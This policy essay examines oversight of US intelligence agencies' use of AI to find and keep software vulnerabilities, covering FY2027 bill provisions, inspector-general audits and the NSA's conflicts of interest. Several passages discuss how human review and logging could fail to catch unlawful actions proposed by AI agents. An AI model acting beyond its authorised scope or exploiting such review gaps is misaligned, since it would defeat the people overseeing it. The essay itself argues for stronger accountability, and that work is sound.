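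An intelligence agency also has 30 days to tell Congress about any significant change in how it decides whether to submit a flaw for review. The wording in the U.S. Code doesn't clearly cover changes in what happens after submission. If a president told the board to keep flaws secret by default, the agencies could go on submitting them as before, and arguably none would have to tell Congress.

### The bills for fiscal year 2027

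Congress normally passes an intelligence authorisation act every year to set budgets and reporting duties. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has the most detailed proposals on AI and software flaws. Section 710 of the version the committee approved in May would require the NSA director to brief the intelligence committees within 90 days on how many flaws AI systems are finding, how this affects the equities process, and whether faster discovery by outside attackers changes the case for disclosure.

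Those are good questions, but the bill calls for a single briefing, which the public would not hear. It also doesn't specify whose AI systems the briefing should cover. A director might comply by describing only what companies had found, without revealing anything about the NSA's own searches.

Another part of section 710 covers flaws in AI systems themselves, such as a weakness that lets an outsider bypass a model's safeguards. The NSA director would evaluate whether the equities process can handle these flaws and whether developers of these systems would receive too many notifications.

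Section 705 would require a classified report every 180 days on "novel" uses of AI that intelligence agencies are considering for the following year. The report would cover the risks of these uses and the tests still needed. A use is novel if it is missing from the agency's inventory of AI uses, breaks a restriction in that inventory or counts as high-impact under executive branch policy. If the NSA's inventory had an entry as broad as "finding software vulnerabilities", a move from scanning American networks to preparing attacks on foreign ones might not count as novel, unless it qualified as high-impact.

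The House committee approved its own version on 20 July. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that the bill would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies and give their shared inspector general new powers. The committee debated the bill in closed session. Its chairman, Rick Crawford, said secret work gives the committee a heightened duty to oversee it rigorously, according to the House Intelligence Committee (2026).

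A more public measure could go through the defence bill. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal, made after a contracting failure in 2025, to write CISA's role in the CVE programme into law. This would help protect the public catalogue of flaws, but it wouldn't show which flaws the government keeps out of it.

Senators disagree about whether their bill strengthens oversight. Mark Warner, the committee's top Democrat, thinks it does, according to his office's *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Wyden, one of three Democrats who voted against the bill, calls it a "dramatic retreat" in his dissent in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Among other things,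 he objects that the top lawyers at the CIA and ODNI would no longer need Senate confirmation.

Wyden also filed two amendments about secret activities that troubled him. The chairman ruled that the amendments had missed a deadline, and the majority upheld the ruling by 9 votes to 8, so the committee never debated them. The activities may have nothing to do with hacking, but even a senator with the right clearance can fail to get such activities discussed, and he can't tell voters what they are.

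### Inspectors general and judges

An inspector general works inside the government but has some independence from the officials under review. The intelligence agencies' shared inspector general can audit programmes, investigate complaints and recommend changes, but can't order an agency to adopt them. According to the *ICIG Semiannual Report* for mid-2024, about 74 per cent of the office's recommendations since fiscal year 2016 had been closed. The office would be well suited to auditing the government's stock of zero-days, because its auditors could open individual files and check whether agencies had submitted every flaw they should have.

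Judges see much less of this work. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, approves electronic surveillance of suspected foreign agents inside the United States. American agencies generally don't need a judge's permission to break into a foreigner's computer abroad, and no court approves a decision to keep a flaw secret. Someone harmed by such a flaw would struggle to sue, since they would probably never find out that the government had known about it.

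Courts have been more useful for getting documents released. After lawsuits, the government released the original charter of the equities process in 2016 and some records on AI model testing this year. Such cases can reveal a policy, but they seldom show how an agency applied it to a particular flaw.

### The British commissioner

In Britain, a senior judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, oversees GCHQ. GCHQ normally needs a minister's warrant to hack into a computer, and one of the commissioner's fellow judges must approve the warrant before it takes effect, except in urgent cases. The commissioner's inspectors can later examine what GCHQ did. The commissioner also reviews the British equities process and publishes an annual report, though the prime minister can withhold parts of it for security reasons.

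Britain concentrates more of the work in one agency than the United States does, but it gives an outsider more access to that work. All members of the American board belong to the executive branch, and no independent judge reviews their decisions.

The British system also has limits. A warrant covers breaking into computers, so the judge who approves it may not learn that an AI model found the vulnerability, or that thousands of British companies run the same software. A judge's approval also doesn't replace published statistics, because citizens must still trust one more person who has seen the secret information, although the judge has no stake in the operation.

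### The NSA's overlapping roles

The NSA collects foreign intelligence, helps decide which software flaws to keep secret, rates companies' AI models and advises on the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. Some of these jobs fit together, because testing a model and defending a network both require people who understand attacks, and both are meant to prevent them.

The NSA has the clearest conflict of interest, because it exploits software flaws and also helps run the process that decides whether to disclose them. JD Supra's *White House Announces Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* explains that the NSA, as the secretariat, oversees the process's communications, documents and records. When the NSA also found the flaw, the other departments must judge it largely from the NSA's description.

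Rating models creates a less obvious conflict of interest. Suppose an unreleased model can find 20 flaws that the NSA has been keeping. The agency could learn this during testing, and the flaws would stay useful to it for longer if the model were released later. It might have good safety reasons to ask for a delay and still benefit from one. Nobody has shown publicly that this has happened, but an outsider couldn't detect it because the benchmark is secret.

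Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes a warning from Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, that developers can refuse to share a model but cannot refuse the NSA's rating of it: "You can't decline the label." The conflict mainly concerns closed models. Defense One reports that in August the White House told developers the testing programme would not include open-weight models.

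At the clearinghouse, it matters greatly whether intelligence staff see a report before the software's maker does. In *When AI Finds a Software Flaw*, Schlangen (2026) asks who decides when the maker is told. Gold Eagle could publish the median time between receiving a report and passing it on, and the number of reports that intelligence agencies saw before the maker did.

The main defence of the NSA's combined roles is that its expertise is scarce. That is a strong reason to have it test models but a weak reason to have it keep the board's records, which takes cleared administrators more than expert hackers. The National Security Council's staff could keep the records at little cost. The NSA could also continue to run the tests while another official set the threshold.

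Section 710 of the Senate bill would instead have the NSA director evaluate the equities process, decide whether flaws in AI systems deserve review and, if so, set up the procedure. The director would have to consult the CIA and the FBI, which also have uses for unrepaired flaws. Consulting CISA, the Treasury or the Commerce Department would be optional.

Wyden's aide suggested to Zero Day that the government could publish how many decisions were unanimous, how many followed an appeal, and how often the agencies that exploit flaws outvoted those that defend against them. These figures would help outsiders judge the conflict. If the defensive agencies lost nearly every contested vote, the board's promised preference for disclosure would look doubtful. Frequent unanimity would be harder to interpret, since it might mean that the agencies really agreed or that smaller departments had stopped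 objecting.

### What human review can catch

The NSA deputy director has promised that a person will always "double-, triple-check" the legality of the agency's AI use. Taken literally, this would require many people. According to a ProPublica investigation republished by Techdirt, Claude Mythos Preview found 231 critical or important bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint software in April. If three people each spent an hour on every finding, the checks would take 693 hours, or nearly five people working full time for a month, and twenty products with as many findings would need more than 90 people.

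The NSA could reasonably answer that nobody needs to check every finding for legality. A flaw in SharePoint isn't information about anybody. Surveillance law matters when an agency uses the flaw to enter a particular computer or read someone's messages, which will happen far less often than finding a flaw. Machines can test whether flaws are real, so people are free to check whose computer the agency wants to enter and whether it may.

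Critics can reply that people become careless when a system is nearly always right. Sampling doesn't fully solve this. If 10 of 1,000 proposed operations were unlawful, a reviewer who checked 100 at random would have about a one-in-three chance of missing them all. The reviewer would need to check about 260 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Review also comes too late if an agent can enter a network before anyone reads its plan.

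Records would make later checks possible. Section 703 of the Senate bill would require the Director of National Intelligence to consider rules for logging what AI agents do to intelligence agencies' information, and to review whether each action can be traced to a cleared person. The director would not have to adopt the logging rules, and they might not cover what an agent does inside a foreign network. The section also excludes systems that only advise a person, so it would not cover a model that only gives an analyst a list of flaws.

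The best way to measure human review would be for an inspector general to secretly plant unlawful proposals among the real ones and publish the share that reviewers caught. The share of real proposals that reviewers reject would be less informative to outsiders, because a rate near zero could mean either that the model rarely proposes anything unlawful or that reviewers approve its proposals without checking them carefully.

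### Company staff inside the work

Companies could in principle be another check, since their engineers reportedly work inside the NSA and their contracts limit some uses of their models. But a company can't see what happens on a classified network unless its staff are there, and those staff can't discuss what they see. A company can refuse most easily before it signs a contract. After that, it must also consider its other dealings with the NSA, which may be buying one of its models while rating the next.

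Supporters of close cooperation say that agencies need the people who built a model to use it well, and that this is normal with complicated equipment. The Senate committee wants more cooperation, and its bill would fund a fellowship for intelligence staff to work at technology companies. Section 701 of the bill would set up a three-year pilot in which the NSA's AI Security Center shares warnings about foreign threats with AI developers. The NSA could not use the pilot to favour one company over another or exclude a company for its political views, which would make it a little safer for companies to refuse other requests. But anything a company told the government under section 701 would be exempt from public records requests.

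Federal law lets contractors' employees, including an engineer who sees something unlawful, take urgent concerns to an inspector general and, under certain conditions, to the intelligence committees. Under the Senate bill, officials could no longer block intelligence whistleblowers by never telling them how to contact Congress securely, because whistleblowers could go ahead after seven days without an answer. Wyden welcomes this change but objects that the bill omits other protections that earlier versions contained. Even when the law allows a report, an engineer might fear that making it would lose the company a valuable contract.

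Agencies could publish the permitted-use clauses of these contracts without naming any target. They could also report how many company employees work inside each agency and how often a company has refused a request. A count of zero would be ambiguous, but the clauses would at least show whether the company had kept a right to refuse.

### Public counts of flaws

The most useful addition to ODNI's public appendix would be how many flaws agencies found with AI each year, how many they disclosed and how many they kept. These counts should be split by severity, because an overall disclosure rate would not show how serious the kept flaws were. An agency that found 1,000 flaws, disclosed 980 minor ones and kept the 20 most severe could truthfully report that it had disclosed 98 per cent. The counts should also include flaws excluded from review and candidate flaws that nobody has checked.

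Intelligence officials might object to publishing the number of vulnerabilities kept, because foreign governments would learn from a sudden rise that American hacking had improved. That harm is real but small, because a total doesn't show which software is affected. ODNI could reduce it further by publishing the number a year late and as a range, such as "50 to 100". The ranges would have to be narrow enough to show whether the stock was growing.

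Outsiders would also need a reason to believe the figures. An inspector general could draw a random sample of flaws from the AI tools' records, check whether each one was counted in the right column, and publish the error rate. Sampling from the tools' records matters because an audit of the board's files would miss any flaw that an agency never submitted.
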